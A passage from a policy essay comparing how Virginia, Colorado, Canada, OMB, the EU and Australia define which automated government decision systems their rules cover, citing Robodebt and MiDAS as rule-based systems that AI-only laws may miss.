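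Virginia's wording again gave companies a reason to add a human reviewer to try to escape the law, an incentive that a test of influence is supposed to remove. Courts and agencies may therefore read the same phrase very differently, and a legislator who borrows "principal basis" from OMB needs to check that nobody has defined it by the official's role.

Colorado's wording has the opposite fault, because almost anything an official sees can alter a decision. Software could alter the outcome by finding Lund's hospital letter, translating it or highlighting a missing date. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, because it excluded technologies such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers unless they played a substantial part in a decision. That exception brings back the original question of what counts as a substantial part.

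Canada's directive is nearly as broad. It covers software that only presents information from several sources to an officer, so it would cover Chinook, the program that visa officers use, if a department built it today. The guide leaves out spam filters, checks for blank fields, and chatbots that only direct people to web pages. It also excludes sorting by plain legal criteria, such as age, but not triage by criteria that the software devised, since that may involve judging which cases are difficult.

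A rule that covers many tools takes a lot of staff time to follow. If a department had 200 tools that affected decisions, and lawyers and privacy staff had to review all 106 questions and answers in the assessment for each one, at a week of work per tool, the reviews would take one person about four years before the department improved anything. Staff might also learn to fill in the form by habit, giving no more attention to the tool that ends care packages than to the one that sorts post.

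Canada's rules cover many systems but require little of those at level I, which need no outside review. Broad coverage is easier to justify if the basic duties are light, such as publishing a short description of the tool, and heavier duties depend on the stakes. OMB's single threshold spares harmless tools all paperwork beyond the inventory, but it gives an agency's lawyers a strong reason to argue that any troublesome system falls below the threshold. The EU's approach lies between the two. It exempts preparatory tools unless they profile people, an exception that closes the most obvious loophole.

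### Rules that cover AI but not arithmetic

Several of these rules would not have covered two of the worst systems, Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. Robodebt divided annual income by the number of fortnights, and MiDAS followed yes-or-no tests that people had written. The EU's AI Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules defined by humans. OMB's memorandum is also limited to AI, so it may not cover a points table that officials wrote, like the one ICE used to rate detainees.

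British law covers systems that apply simple rules because its scope depends on how a person was involved, not on the type of software. Canada's directive also covers simple rules, but excludes software that automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria. A department that built something like Robodebt could claim that it had only automated a calculation. The better reading is that the system would be in scope because it replaced an officer's judgement on whether a debt existed. But the department itself first assesses whether the directive applies, and the Australian officials who ran Robodebt went ahead despite warnings from lawyers.

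Australia plans a framework that would deal with this. After the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended legislation on automated decisions, the attorney-general's department consulted on it in late 2024 and early 2025. The proposal covered all automated decisions, including simple calculations, and the safeguards under discussion included notifying the people affected, having a human review decisions and publishing the rules behind the software. No general statute seems to have followed yet, which is partly why the aged care dispute had to go through the Senate and the Ombudsman.

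The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the Australian government, updated its AI policy for federal agencies on 1 December 2025 and gave them until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the impact of the AI uses it covers. An assessment might help with the NDIS budget tools, but it would do less for aged care if officials decided that an algorithm made of fixed scores was not AI. Then an older person whose funding level no assessor may change would depend on the aged care rules alone, while a chatbot could need a full assessment.
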